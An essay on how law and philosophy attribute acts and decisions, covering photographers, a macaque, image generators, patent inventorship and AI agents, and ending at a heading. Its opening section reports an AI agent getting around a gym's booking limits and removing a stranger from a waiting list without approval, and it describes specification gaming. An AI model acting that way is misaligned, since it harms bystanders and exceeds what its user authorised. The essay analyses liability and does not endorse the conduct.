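# Who Decided? Legal and Philosophical Tests Applied to Cameras, Animals and AI Systems

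## Causing, deciding and answering for an outcome

In law and philosophy, attribution means treating an act, a statement or a state of mind as belonging to a particular person. This is usually easy, as when someone throws a stone and breaks a window. It is harder when a person's involvement in a result is indirect and something other than a human being comes in between. When a camera records a picture, a police dog climbs into a car or a computer issues a tax demand, a court may have to decide whether a person made the choice that mattered, the camera, dog or computer made it, or there was no choice at all. Copyright in the picture, the legality of the police search and the validity of the tax demand can depend on the answer. Judges have developed several tests for such cases since the nineteenth century, and philosophers have proposed others.

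AI agents have added a new group of cases. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking several steps on its own, such as browsing, buying or writing code. One Australian episode in 2026 had small consequences but raises most of the difficulties.

### The fitness-class case

In August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported on a man, identified only as Andrew, who had asked an AI agent to book his morning gym classes. He used OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, reportedly running on Anthropic's Claude model. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the agent got around the gym's booking limits and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. It removed another customer from the list, which moved him from fourth place to third. When he asked it to put the other customer back, it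 replied that it could not.

Most of this rests on the user's account. He works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses, and Information Age noted that many readers doubted him for that reason. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government agency responsible for cyber security, issued a public notice about the report, but the notice (ASD, 2026) relied on the broadcaster's story and added no findings. The published versions also differ. The AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, dates the event to 30 April, while *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) puts it in August, when the press picked it up. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the other customer loses a place in the class, not on the waiting list. The case would raise the same questions even if some of these details turned out to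 be wrong.

### What caused it, who chose it, who must answer

In the simplest sense, a cause is anything without which the outcome would not have happened, so most outcomes have many causes. An engineering director at the security company Illumio named three to Information Age: the user's goal, the software's autonomy, and the booking system's weak security. If any one of them had been absent, the other customer would probably have kept the place.

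Fewer candidates remain when the question is who chose the outcome. The programmers who left the booking system insecure didn't choose a victim. The people who wrote OpenClaw and the people who trained Claude presumably never thought about this gym. The user wanted a better place, but according to ASD he had not explicitly approved the removal. It seems, then, that either the software made the choice or nobody did.

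The user may have played a larger part than the headlines suggested, though. Unless someone drops out, moving up a queue pushes someone else back, so his request to move up could be read as a request to displace a stranger. On a kinder reading, he was only asking what the booking system allowed. Even on the harsher reading, he did not ask the software to remove anyone from the list.

Answering for an outcome, as distinct from causing or deciding it, means having to pay for it, put it right or take the punishment. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* listed the user, the developers of OpenClaw, the company behind the model and the gym as candidates, with little settled law for choosing among them. Only the software singled out this particular customer, but the technology lawyer Hayden Delaney, quoted in the article, said it could not be liable because it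 is not a legal person. Criminal law does not easily solve this problem, because the Australian hacking offences require proof that a person intended the unauthorised access. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* points out that this could be difficult to prove when an AI model acts of its own accord.

Causing an outcome, deciding on it and answering for it are also separate in much older situations. Suppose a gale tears a branch from a tree and the branch dents a parked car. The wind caused the damage, and nobody chose it. If the tree's owner took reasonable care of it, nobody has to pay for the damage. If the tree was visibly rotten, its owner may well have to pay, despite not having chosen where or when the branch would fall.

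Suppose a delivery driver takes a bend too fast and knocks down a garden wall. The driver chose the speed, but the employer, who was in an office miles away, must usually pay for the wall as well. This is called vicarious liability, which means liability for a wrong committed by someone else. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains that the rule would not apply under English law if an AI agent took the driver's place, because vicarious liability requires another person who committed the wrong, and an AI system is not a person.

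A four-year-old who throws a toy through a neighbour's window has caused the damage and, in any ordinary sense, chosen to throw. Courts rarely make a child of that age pay. In England the parents are liable only if they were careless themselves, for example in supervising the child, whereas French law makes them liable even without fault. Who pays, if anyone does, therefore depends on the country's law and, in England, on the parents' conduct, although the child decided to throw in every case.

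Lawyers who write about AI mostly start with who must answer for an outcome. Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) describes the taskforce, a group under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, as working to clarify how English law applies to new technologies. The taskforce published a legal statement on liability for AI harms in July 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields, it reasoned that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be liable, so responsibility has to fall on somebody else, and existing English law can generally allocate it. Australian lawyers reach a similar position for businesses. Mallesons' *Agentic AI* advises organisations that they will in many cases be liable for what their AI agents do or fail to do.

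Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* quotes the taskforce's view that English private law had never before needed to address autonomy "other than in humans". That is open to question, because English courts have had rules for centuries on dogs that bite and cattle that stray without anyone's instruction. AI may be new only in a narrower sense, as a thing that moves by itself, takes instructions in ordinary language and can spend money.

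### From an instruction to steps that nobody specified

An AI agent combines an AI model, which produces text in response to text, with an ordinary program. The program carries out some of the model's text as commands, such as a web search, a payment or a change to a file, and feeds each result back to the model as new input. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the cheapest flight to a conference next week. The model first breaks the instruction into subgoals, such as searching several airlines, comparing prices and entering payment details. It generates a command for one subgoal, receives the result, and uses it to generate the next command, sometimes after revising the subgoals. If an airline's website rejects a request, the rejection becomes part of the input, and the next command may be another way to reach the same goal. The loop runs until the model's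 output marks the task as finished or some limit stops it. The user gave the agent a goal, and no person specified the individual commands it used to pursue it.

Ordinary software can also surprise its makers, but usually because of a mistake in rules that somebody wrote. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, contrasts this with AI systems, which can act in ways that their developers neither explicitly programmed nor entirely foresaw. One familiar result is specification gaming, in which software technically achieves the objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user meant. ASD classified the gym incident as specification gaming and named ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries among the conditions that make it more likely.

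None of this requires the software to have a mind. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Tuquero that the recent incidents were like a chess program beating him, because in both cases a program is pursuing its objectives. The comparison is also good because the programmers of a strong chess engine chose to build something that wins, but could not have found most of its moves themselves. It would be odd to credit them with choosing the sacrifice on move 23. In a friendly game, it doesn't matter whether the programmers or the program chose the move.

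Developers also influence an AI agent's steps without specifying them. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from the leading companies usually reject the kind of behaviour seen at the gym. If so, people who trained a model months earlier can determine whether a stranger keeps a place on a waiting list, even though they never thought about that list. It is hard to say whether this influence amounts to choosing the outcome.

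Axios reported in *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) that, across dozens of incidents, "humans defined the objective while the agents improvised the means". Yao describes this as humans controlling the "what" and agents controlling the "how", and in the gym case almost all the harm lay in the "how". Yao concludes that courts should stop looking for a single decision by a single actor and instead study the log of the interaction to find the point at which events went beyond the task the user had authorised. Human intentions behind a loosely worded instruction are hard to prove, and researchers cannot yet read a model's internal workings well enough for a trial.

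This is attractive for compensation claims because a judge can read a log as evidence. The difficulty remains, however, because an instruction can authorise more than its author had in mind, as Yao acknowledges and the request to move up the waiting list illustrates. It also does not help where a legal rule refers to a choice or a state of mind. If a statute gives copyright to an author, or punishes a person who intended to gain access, a court must decide who the author was or what the person intended, however complete the log is.

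### Agents, tools and legal persons

Much of the confusion comes from the word "agent", which has three meanings. Engineers use it for the kind of software just described. Tuquero defines AI agents as software systems that work on their own to complete tasks people give them, unlike chatbots, which respond to a question or prompt. Calling OpenClaw an AI agent in this sense describes how it operates and implies nothing about minds or legal duties.

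In philosophy, an agent is something that acts, such as a swimmer, rather than something that events merely happen to, such as a drifting log. Philosophers disagree about what else agency requires. Michael Bratman's theory, for example, ties intentional action to an agent's plans. Yao draws on this theory to argue that present AI systems imitate some features of shared planning without making the commitments that go with it.

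In law, an agent is someone authorised to act for another, the principal, who is bound by those acts. An estate agent who signs a contract with the seller's authority binds the seller. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard summary of American law, under which the principal agrees that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. Because the agent must consent, it is awkward to call software a legal agent. Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask instead whether the person or company that deployed the software authorised what it did.

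The law of agency has several ways of answering that. Actual authority comes from what the principal has communicated, either by express instruction or by implication from the task. Apparent authority comes from what the principal has led outsiders reasonably to believe. Under ratification, a principal who knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act may be treated as having authorised it. The user in the gym case had given no express instruction to remove anyone, and by his own account he asked the software to reverse the removal, which is close to the opposite of ratifying it. It is harder to say whether his request to be moved up implied authority to remove somebody.

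A tool, in the legal sense, is something whose effects count as the acts of the person who uses it. The burglar breaks the lock, even though the crowbar touched it. Yao reserves the term for cases in which a person keeps step-by-step control, as with a calculator or a text editor. These two uses can conflict. A court could hold a user to everything that an AI agent did, and so treat it as a tool in the legal sense, although the user controlled hardly any of the steps. (Engineers have a third use: they call the search engines and payment services that an AI agent operates its "tools".)

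A legal person is anything that the law allows to hold rights and duties. Human beings are legal persons, and so are companies, which can own property and pay damages although they have no bodies or minds. A company can do these things only because the law attributes to it the acts and knowledge of certain people, such as its directors. The law can therefore attribute an act to a legal person that did not physically perform it or even think about it.

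### Four kinds of test

Four approaches recur in disputes about cameras, animals, software and AI systems. Under a control test, a result belongs to whoever's choices fixed its relevant features. Under a status test, a being qualifies only if it is of a certain kind, such as human, whatever it did. Under a mental-process test, there is a decision only if a mind reached a conclusion. Under a deeming rule, a statute treats an automated output as a particular person's act.

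Courts look for a choice under both the control test and the mental-process test, but the tests can differ on where that choice lies. For example, someone who sets up a machine in every detail and then falls asleep controls what it produces but isn't thinking about the product when it appears. A status test can end a case before anyone examines how the result came about. Under a deeming rule, a court can name the person who must answer for an outcome without settling whether anyone decided anything. Two parties may therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whose act it was, because they rely on different tests.

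## Control over the result: photographers and image generators

Copyright is the exclusive right to copy and sell a creative work, and it usually goes first to the work's author. For decades after photography was invented, it was unclear whether a photograph had an author, because light and chemicals formed the picture. In the leading American decision, *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony* (1884), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the control test and found that the photograph did have an author. Officials and courts now have to apply that test to image generators, AI systems that turn a written description (a prompt) into a picture.

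### The portrait of Oscar Wilde

Napoleon Sarony, a New York celebrity photographer, took a series of portraits of Oscar Wilde in 1882. A lithographic company copied one of them and put 85,000 prints on sale. When Sarony sued, the company argued that Congress had no power to protect photographs. The US Constitution lets Congress give "authors" exclusive rights in their "writings", and the company claimed a photograph was neither a writing nor the work of an author.

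The company argued that a painter or engraver gives visible form to an idea, whereas a camera only transfers the outlines of an existing object to a plate. It said that the inventors of the camera and the chemicals might deserve patents, but that the photographer only operated the equipment, which left no room for originality and could at best produce an accurate picture.

The U.S. Supreme Court read the constitutional words broadly. It adopted a dictionary definition of an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin", and noted that Congress had protected maps and charts since 1790. It concluded that Congress could also protect photographs, so far as they represented the author's original intellectual conceptions. The Court held that Sarony's photograph of Wilde met this condition and that Sarony was its author, based on the trial court's findings that he posed Wilde, selected and arranged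 the costume, draperies and accessories, arranged the light and shade, and evoked the expression he wanted.

The decision was narrower than its later reputation suggests. The Court said that the mechanical objection "may be true in regard to the ordinary production of a photograph", and expressly left that question open. It also required a supposed author who sued to prove the thought and conception behind the work, because officials examined patent claims in advance but not copyright claims.

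The Court drew support from an English case from the previous year, *Nottage v. Jackson*. The owners of a London photographic business had sent an employee to a country town to photograph the Australian cricket team, then registered themselves as the picture's authors. They lost because the English court held that the employee was the author. One judge, Brett, described the author as the "effective cause" of the picture, the person who had put the cricketers in position, and another, Cotton, as the "inventive or master mind".

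Both descriptions fitted the employee, but they can fit different people. If the owners had drawn a plan showing where each cricketer should stand, the employee who followed it would still have been the effective cause of the picture, but the owners would have had the better claim to be the master mind. The difficulty is greater with image generators, because the user conceives of a picture and software produces it.

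Sarony's studio already divided the work. The law professor Christine Haight Farley explains in *The Lingering Effects of Copyright's Response to the Invention of Photography* (2004) that Sarony employed a cameraman, Benjamin Richardson, to operate the camera. She found no evidence that Sarony directed Richardson's technical choices, which could include the angle, the focus and the moment of exposure. Wilde carefully constructed his public image, and Farley also doubts that he owed his trademark pose, with his head resting on his hand, to Sarony. The Court took its list of creative acts from Sarony's account, which covered only what happened before the shutter opened. Farley points out that this conveniently let courts go on treating photographs as objective evidence, because it placed all the human choices before the camera recorded the image.

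If she is right, the Court may have credited Sarony with features that other people had chosen. Later judges have separated features more carefully. In *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008), a federal appeals court considered digital models that a company had built as accurate likenesses of Toyota cars. Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the opinion before he joined the Supreme Court, read *Burrow-Giles* as protecting a photograph only to the extent that it reflects the photographer's decisions about matters such as pose, background and lighting. The company lost because the models, though they took skilled labour to make, were not original.

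### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

*Meshwerks* binds the federal court in Colorado where Jason Allen is seeking copyright in *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. Allen made the picture in 2022 with Midjourney, a commercial image generator, and it won an art competition at a state fair. According to the law firm McBrayer, the U.S. Copyright Office refused his application in December 2022, rejected two requests to reconsider in 2023, and has been defending his lawsuit since September 2024.

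According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Allen entered prompts at least 624 times, and each time Midjourney returned a grid of four images. He used a feature that generates four variations on a chosen image, accepted one of the results, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software.

Allen's argument starts from *Burrow-Giles*, under which a person who uses a camera can be an author even though a machine forms the picture. An image generator is also a machine under a person's direction, he argues, and Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* summarises his motion of August 2025 as equating its use with the use of a camera. Allen also says that he made the same kind of choices as Sarony. His prompts covered the scene, composition, colours, tone and style, and he refined his idea more than 600 times. He argues that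 chance is no obstacle, because the law has long protected lucky photographs. On this argument, he is the author of the image just as Sarony was the author of the portrait.

The Office agrees that using a machine does not rule out authorship and that an author need not physically make the work. Allen also cited Farley's article as evidence that assistants helped stage Sarony's scenes, but the Office replied that this was irrelevant because the Supreme Court had not considered it. The Office disagrees with Allen about what his prompts contributed. It compares him to an art collector who commissions a painting, gives the artist general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one. The collector supplies ideas, which copyright does not protect, and the artist turns them into a particular picture.

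American courts drew this line long before image generators existed. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman who told programmers what her company's software should do was not an author of the software. In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes* (1990), a builder who gave a draughtsman a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings was not an author of the drawings. By contrast, *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991) held that a man could be the author of a map prepared by a printing firm, because he had directed the work in specific detail and the firm had only transcribed it.

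The U.S. Copyright Office cites Midjourney's own documentation to show that the software did more than transcribe. In it, the company warns users that the software will randomise whatever a prompt leaves out, and that a request for a party with no cake will probably produce a cake. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve pitchers that differed in shape, shade of green and the colour of the owl's eyes. A request for a bunny with low ears produced several with high ears. The Office therefore counts Allen's 624 prompts against his claim, arguing that he had to keep trying because he could not determine what the software would produce.

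That inference needs more support, since a novelist can rewrite a sentence thirty times and still control it. It matters more whether each attempt builds on the last. The Office says the record contains no evidence that Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the final one, and that at each stage he could only accept or reject a whole image. This seems slightly overstated, since the variations feature used a chosen image as its starting point. Earlier results presumably also taught Allen what to ask for, but a collector can learn this from a painter's rejected sketches without becoming the painter.

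Allen has also made his claim harder to prove by refusing to show the Office his prompts, which he said would be like explaining a magic trick. Without them, nobody can check which features of the picture he specified, and under *Burrow-Giles* the claimant must prove this. The Office says he could probably have registered the work if he had disclaimed the part that Midjourney generated, so the dispute is about the generated image, not his work in Photoshop.

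The comparison with commissioning may explain why Allen is not the author, but a separate rule is needed to conclude that nobody is. The author of a commissioned painting is the painter. Midjourney cannot fill that role, because an appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that the author must be human.

In a footnote, the U.S. Copyright Office says that the case does not concern newer models, released since early 2025, that let users edit an image step by step in plain English. This is a large concession, because someone who can keep a figure, move the lamp behind it and then change the colour of its coat is doing something much closer to what Sarony did in his studio. A ruling against Allen might therefore have little bearing on pictures made that way.

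The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) described the case as pending on 28 May, and McBrayer had expected a decision in the second or third quarter of the year.

### A wildlife camera, a snapshot and a splash of paint

Older techniques also raise the question of how much control is needed. Some wildlife cameras take a picture whenever an animal's body heat trips a sensor, so nobody chooses the moment, the animal or its pose. Farley notes that *Burrow-Giles* does not easily resolve similar cases, such as pictures from surveillance cameras and satellites. The fact that nobody pressed the shutter can't be decisive, since Sarony didn't press it either. The preparation matters more. A photographer who frames a fallen log and places lamps to light a passing leopard from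 the side has fixed the background, the framing and the light, whereas a biologist who straps cameras to forty trees to count leopards has fixed little about any one picture except the place.

The control test would probably make the photographer an author and leave the biologist's claim in doubt, although both cameras worked in the same way. The leopard caused the exposure in both cases, but it did not choose to make a picture. (In *Naruto v. Slater*, where a monkey was the claimant, the court relied on who may sue under the Copyright Act and not on control.)

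The Supreme Court left undecided whether copyright covers the "ordinary production" of a photograph, such as an amateur's snapshot. Farley reads the Court's reasoning as counting against protection, because someone who takes a casual snapshot arranges nothing. Later courts still found authorship in most photographs, often by repeating the list of Sarony's acts even where it fitted awkwardly. In *Falk v. Brett Lithographing* (1891), the court upheld the copyright in a photograph of a mother and child whom the photographer had arranged, although the child had put a finger in its mouth without direction.

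American law now requires only a minimal degree of creativity, which a photographer can supply by choosing an angle or moment. But the resulting copyright may not cover most of what the photograph shows. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013), the copyright in a photograph of a girl riding piggyback on her father did not cover the pose, their clothes or the church behind them, because the photographer had not created any of those.

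In *Alfred Bell v. Catalda* (1951), a case about engravings of old paintings, the court suggested that a copyist whose hand slipped at a clap of thunder could adopt the accidental variation "as his and copyright it". Allen relied on this passage to claim what Midjourney had produced by chance. The U.S. Copyright Office answered that the remark was not essential to the decision and concerned accidents in a person's own work. It added that randomness does not in itself bar registration, but in Midjourney's case it shows how much of the picture did not come from the user.

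This distinction works well for a painter who reacts to each splash by scraping it off, painting around it or throwing another. The finished canvas then reflects many choices, even if the shape of every drop was luck. It works less well for a painter who throws one sponge and signs the canvas. That painter has controlled the result about as little as someone who types a single prompt, yet most people would probably still call the painter the author. One reason may be that no one else contributed to the splash, whereas a generator's output depends on training data that usually includes other people's pictures.

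### How much control is enough

In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office accepts that a person who uses AI to assist their own creativity can have copyright in the result. Whether the human contribution is sufficient has to be judged case by case. In practice, the Office has been strict about control. In 2023 it refused to register a picture that Ankit Sahni had made by feeding his own photograph of a sunset into an AI tool and asking for a version in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Sahni had chosen the photograph and the style, but in the Office's view he had too little creative control over what the tool generated.

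The Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) that hard work does not earn copyright, so effort cannot settle how much control is enough, and the number of prompts is a poor measure too. Central Florida Public Media's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (2026) reports on a pending California lawsuit over Tung Tung Sahur, a cartoon character that an Indonesian man known as Noxa made in fifteen minutes with seven prompts. GamesBeat's *The battle over Tung Tung Tung Sahur is testing the limits* quotes the first prompt as "draw a pentungan sahur with a face and legs". A pentungan sahur is a drum used to wake people before dawn during Ramadan. A game company that uses the character says that nobody owns it. A lawyer for the company representing Noxa replies that even a drawing made in thirty seconds can have copyright.

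He is right that speed is irrelevant, but someone who draws for thirty seconds decides where every line goes, and Noxa did not. Mark McKenna, a law professor at UCLA, told NPR that the character could still have a chance at copyright protection because the standard for originality is low. He would not predict how many prompts an author would need. But his point about originality addresses only part of the Office's objection. A walking drum with a face may be highly original, but anyone is free to use the idea, and Noxa would still have to show that the particular face and limbs came from him.

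A better measure of control, illustrated by the twelve owl pitchers, is how much the result varies when the instruction stays the same. This measure is imperfect because many generators return an identical image from the same prompt and starting random noise, and repeatability does not help the user predict the image beforehand. Changing the instruction and seeing whether the picture changes as the person intended would be more informative. Sarony could ask Wilde to lower his chin and see it lowered, while the user who asked Midjourney for low ears often got high ones. By this measure, control is a matter of degree, and a person can control some features of a picture but not others.

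### Choosing among outputs

When Allen picked one image and rejected the rest, he decided which finished image to keep, which is different from deciding what it would look like. The U.S. Copyright Office treats his choice as a client's approval of someone else's work. Allen accepts that picking a shell on a beach may not make the shell one's own.

Farley gives reasons to take selection more seriously. She criticises American law for defining the author as someone who creates rather than someone who selects among existing things, and traces this preference to the arguments over photography in Sarony's day. Sarony took 27 shots of Wilde and registered only 11, but the Court gave him no credit for that choice. She suggests the Court could have held that selecting a scene to photograph is already more than transcription. Farley was writing two decades before the Office's report, but her criticism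 applies to it as well. At least one scholar has supported Allen in court. Professor Edward Lee filed a brief on his side in September 2025, according to Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*.

The Copyright Office does credit selection in one situation, when someone chooses and arranges many pictures. This creates a new sequence, which choosing a single picture does not. When Kristina Kashtanova claimed copyright in a comic book illustrated with Midjourney, the Office registered the text and how she had selected and arranged the images with it, but not the images themselves.

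Repeated choices are harder to dismiss when each round starts from the picture chosen in the previous one. Someone who picks one of four variations, gets four variations on that one, and continues for ten rounds has followed one of more than a million possible paths. If every round starts afresh, as the Office says of Allen's prompts, 624 grids amount to a single choice from about 2,500 pictures. Plant breeders also work by repeated selection, and a prize rose clearly owes something to its breeder. But copyright law has not protected that kind of influence so far. In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), an appeals court denied protection to a planted wildflower garden because it owed its form to the forces of nature.

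## Who may count as an author or inventor: monkeys and AI systems

Sarony, Allen and the wildflower gardener were all human, so their cases depended largely on how much of the result came from them. When the proposed author is an animal or a machine, courts have mostly applied a status test. A judge can accept that a monkey took a photograph, or that a computer produced a picture, and still hold that it cannot be the author because the law reserves authorship for humans.

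### The macaque's photographs

In 2011 the wildlife photographer David Slater left his camera unattended in a reserve on Sulawesi, Indonesia. Naruto, a seven-year-old crested macaque, allegedly took several photographs of himself with it. Slater published them in a book that named him and his company as the copyright owners, although one caption described a macaque that "smiles at itself while pressing the shutter button on a camera". In 2015 the animal rights organisation PETA sued for copyright infringement on Naruto's behalf.

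In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered two kinds of standing, or entitlement to bring a claim. Constitutional standing requires a concrete injury that a court could remedy. There had been no trial, so the judges took as true PETA's allegations that Naruto was the author and had lost money. On that basis, he had constitutional standing. The judges were unhappy with this result, but they were bound by their court's earlier decision in a case about naval sonar. A lawyer had brought that case in the name of all the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises, and the court held that the Constitution did not rule out claims by animals.

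Naruto lost on statutory standing. Under the whale decision, an animal can sue under a statute only if the statute plainly allows it, and the Copyright Act does not. The judges added that the Act lets an author's widow, widower and children inherit certain rights, and that these words imply a human author.

The case also showed how awkward it is for someone else to exercise an animal's rights. PETA settled with Slater, who agreed to give a quarter of his earnings from the book to charities protecting the macaques' habitat, and both sides then asked the court to drop the appeal. The Ninth Circuit decided it anyway and noted in a footnote that Naruto was not a party to the settlement. One of the three judges, N.R. Smith, would have dismissed the case without considering the Copyright Act, because PETA had no special relationship with Naruto that would let it speak for him.

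Strictly, the decision concerns who may sue. It left open who made the pictures and whether Slater had any copyright in them. Under a control test, that would depend on what he had decided before the macaque pressed the button, such as the camera's position and settings.

### A book from celestial beings and a garden

Two decades earlier, in *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997), the Ninth Circuit had considered a copyright dispute over The Urantia Book, a religious text that both sides believed celestial beings had composed. The book had reached the public through a patient of a Chicago psychiatrist, Dr Sadler. Kristen Maaherra, a reader who had distributed the full text on computer disks, argued that it could have no copyright because it lacked human creativity. The trial judge had rejected this argument in 1995, holding that authorship need not "stem from human effort".

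The Ninth Circuit agreed with Maaherra that the law required some human creativity, but found enough of it in the book. The court treated the book's celestial origin as a matter of faith and looked for the first people to select and arrange the teachings. Sadler's followers had asked the spirits specific questions, which shaped the book's structure.

The humans contributed little. In a later case about the same book, the Tenth Circuit (2003) recorded that the followers typed up the papers without rearranging them and corrected only spelling and capital letters. Asking questions and receiving text in reply is much like using a chatbot, so the 1997 decision seems to treat prompting more generously than the U.S. Copyright Office has in Allen's case. However, a copyright in selection and arrangement covers only those features, not each sentence.

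The garden case shows how easily status and control can be confused. In *Chapman Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), the Seventh Circuit repeated the rule that authors must be human, but Kelley, a well-known painter, obviously met it. He had selected 48 to 60 species of wildflower and placed them to bloom in sequence. He sued after the park authority cut his two elliptical beds to less than half their size and made them rectangular. He lost partly for a reason about control, that natural forces determined most of the garden's appearance at any moment, and partly because a garden changes too much to count as a fixed copy of a work. The court said a written planting plan could have had copyright, although Kelley would have made the same choices in drawing it up.

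### The Creativity Machine

In 2019 Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, set out to test the status rule by applying to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the author and himself as the owner, and wrote that a machine had created the work autonomously. The Copyright Office refused. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025).

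The Copyright Act does not define "author", so the court inferred the meaning from the rest of the statute. Copyright belongs to the author from the moment of creation, so the author must be able to own property. It usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and the author's spouse and children can inherit certain rights. An owner must sign to transfer the copyright. The Act protects unpublished works whatever the author's nationality or domicile, and it requires joint authors to intend to merge their contributions. Wherever the Act mentions machines, it treats them as things that people own, use and repair.

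The court conceded that none of these provisions was decisive on its own. A childless writer is still an author, and so were married women in the nineteenth century, when the law prevented them from owning their copyrights. But the court argued that the provisions make sense together only if authors are human. This is a convincing reading of what Congress meant in 1976. It also fits the period, since the Copyright Office had formally required a human author since 1973. A commission that Congress set up to study computers and copyright compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter, calling it an "inert instrument" that does only what a person directs it to do. This description fits a modern image generator poorly, but the court was using it as evidence of what people thought in the 1970s.

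Thaler's best reply was that companies can be authors, although they are not human either. Under the rule on works made for hire, an employer is "considered the author" of what an employee creates at work. The court relied heavily on the word "considered", which it took to mean that a human being must first create the work, and the law then treats the employer as if it were the author. Thaler could not claim the picture as the Creativity Machine's employer, because it had no human author.

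Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine. The appeals court declined to consider this argument because he had told the Copyright Office that the machine worked autonomously, had first claimed to be the author in the trial court, and had not properly challenged that court's finding that he had waived the claim. The decision therefore does not settle whether someone who builds and runs an image generator is the author of its pictures. The court stressed that people can hold copyright in works they make with AI's help, and left disputes about how much help is too much for other cases.

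The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the decision on 2 March 2026. According to Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, this leaves works created entirely by autonomous AI systems without copyright in the United States. Declining review does not endorse the lower court's reasoning, and the justices may return to the subject. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* predicted little practical effect, because an applicant could name the person who created, operated or used the AI. Allen's case suggests that naming a person is not always enough, since he named himself and the Copyright Office still refused him because he had too little control.

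### DABUS and the patent offices

Thaler made a similar argument about patents, which give temporary exclusive rights over new inventions. He filed applications in several countries for a food container and a flashing emergency light, and named another of his AI systems, DABUS, as the inventor.

The Federal Circuit, the American court that hears patent appeals, rejected Thaler's applications in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). Its task was easier than the D.C. Circuit's because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which ordinarily means a human being. The Act also refers to an inventor as "himself or herself".

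The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents* (2023). It held that an inventor under the Patents Act 1977 must be a natural person, meaning a human being and not a company. Thaler also claimed the inventions because he owned the machine, DABUS, much as a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf. The court rejected this argument because the principle applies to physical property, not to ideas for inventions. It added that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had said that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool.

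In 2024 the German Federal Court of Justice also held that only a human being could be the inventor, but it let Thaler's application go forward. As an alternative, he had offered to name himself as the inventor and add that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention. The court accepted this wording because it clearly named a human being, and it treated the addition as legally irrelevant. It thought that a human contribution that significantly influenced the overall result could be enough, and that no known system found inventions without any human preparation or influence.

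The US Patent and Trademark Office issued new guidance on inventions made with AI in November 2025. Its February 2024 guidance had applied a test for joint inventors, which required each person to have contributed significantly to the invention. The new guidance drops that test where one person works with an AI system, which it classes as an instrument, like laboratory equipment. Inventorship then depends on conception, which American patent law defines as the formation in the inventor's mind of a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention.

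Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a molecule that will block a certain protein, and it returns a structure the chemist would never have thought of. In Germany, the chemist could probably be named as the inventor for having prepared and prompted the search. In the United States, the chemist would have to show that the definite idea of the molecule formed in a human mind, which is difficult if the structure first appeared on the screen. The American rule therefore adds a mental-process test to the status test, which requires only that the inventor be human.

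### For and against a machine author

The simplest argument for naming a machine as the inventor is accuracy. If DABUS alone produced the design of the container, an application that names a person is misleading. An Australian judge, Jonathan Beach, accepted a version of this argument in 2021. He reasoned that "inventor" is a noun like "dishwasher", which can refer to a person or a thing, and that nothing in the Australian statute excluded a machine. An appeal court overturned his decision the next year.

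Thaler's other main argument was that people may invest less in creative machines if anyone can copy what the machines produce. He wanted the rights for himself and did not ask for the Creativity Machine to own anything.

The D.C. Circuit answered that machines do not respond to economic incentives, and that people who use them can still earn copyright in their own contributions. The first point misses Thaler's argument, which concerned the incentives of the people who build and run the machines. The second is a better answer, but it leaves out people who spend a great deal on a machine yet contribute too little to a picture to be its author. The machine cannot be the author either, because it is not human, so the picture has no author and anyone may copy it.

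A lack of copyright seems tolerable for pictures, because there is no shortage of them and free copying benefits the public. The lack of a patent could matter more for medicines, because a company may not pay for clinical trials without one. Even then, Parliament could give exclusive rights to whoever financed or organised the work, without pretending that a machine is an inventor. The UK did something similar for copyright in 1988, when it defined the author of a computer-generated work as the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation.

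A more practical objection is that the present rules reward people for playing down what the machine did. Thaler lost in Washington partly because he had insisted that no human contributed to the picture. Another applicant with an identical picture might have registered it without difficulty by being less candid on the form. Naming the machine would remove that temptation only if the human applicant could still obtain the rights, which is why Thaler wanted the machine named and the rights for himself.

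### What these rulings leave open about machine decisions

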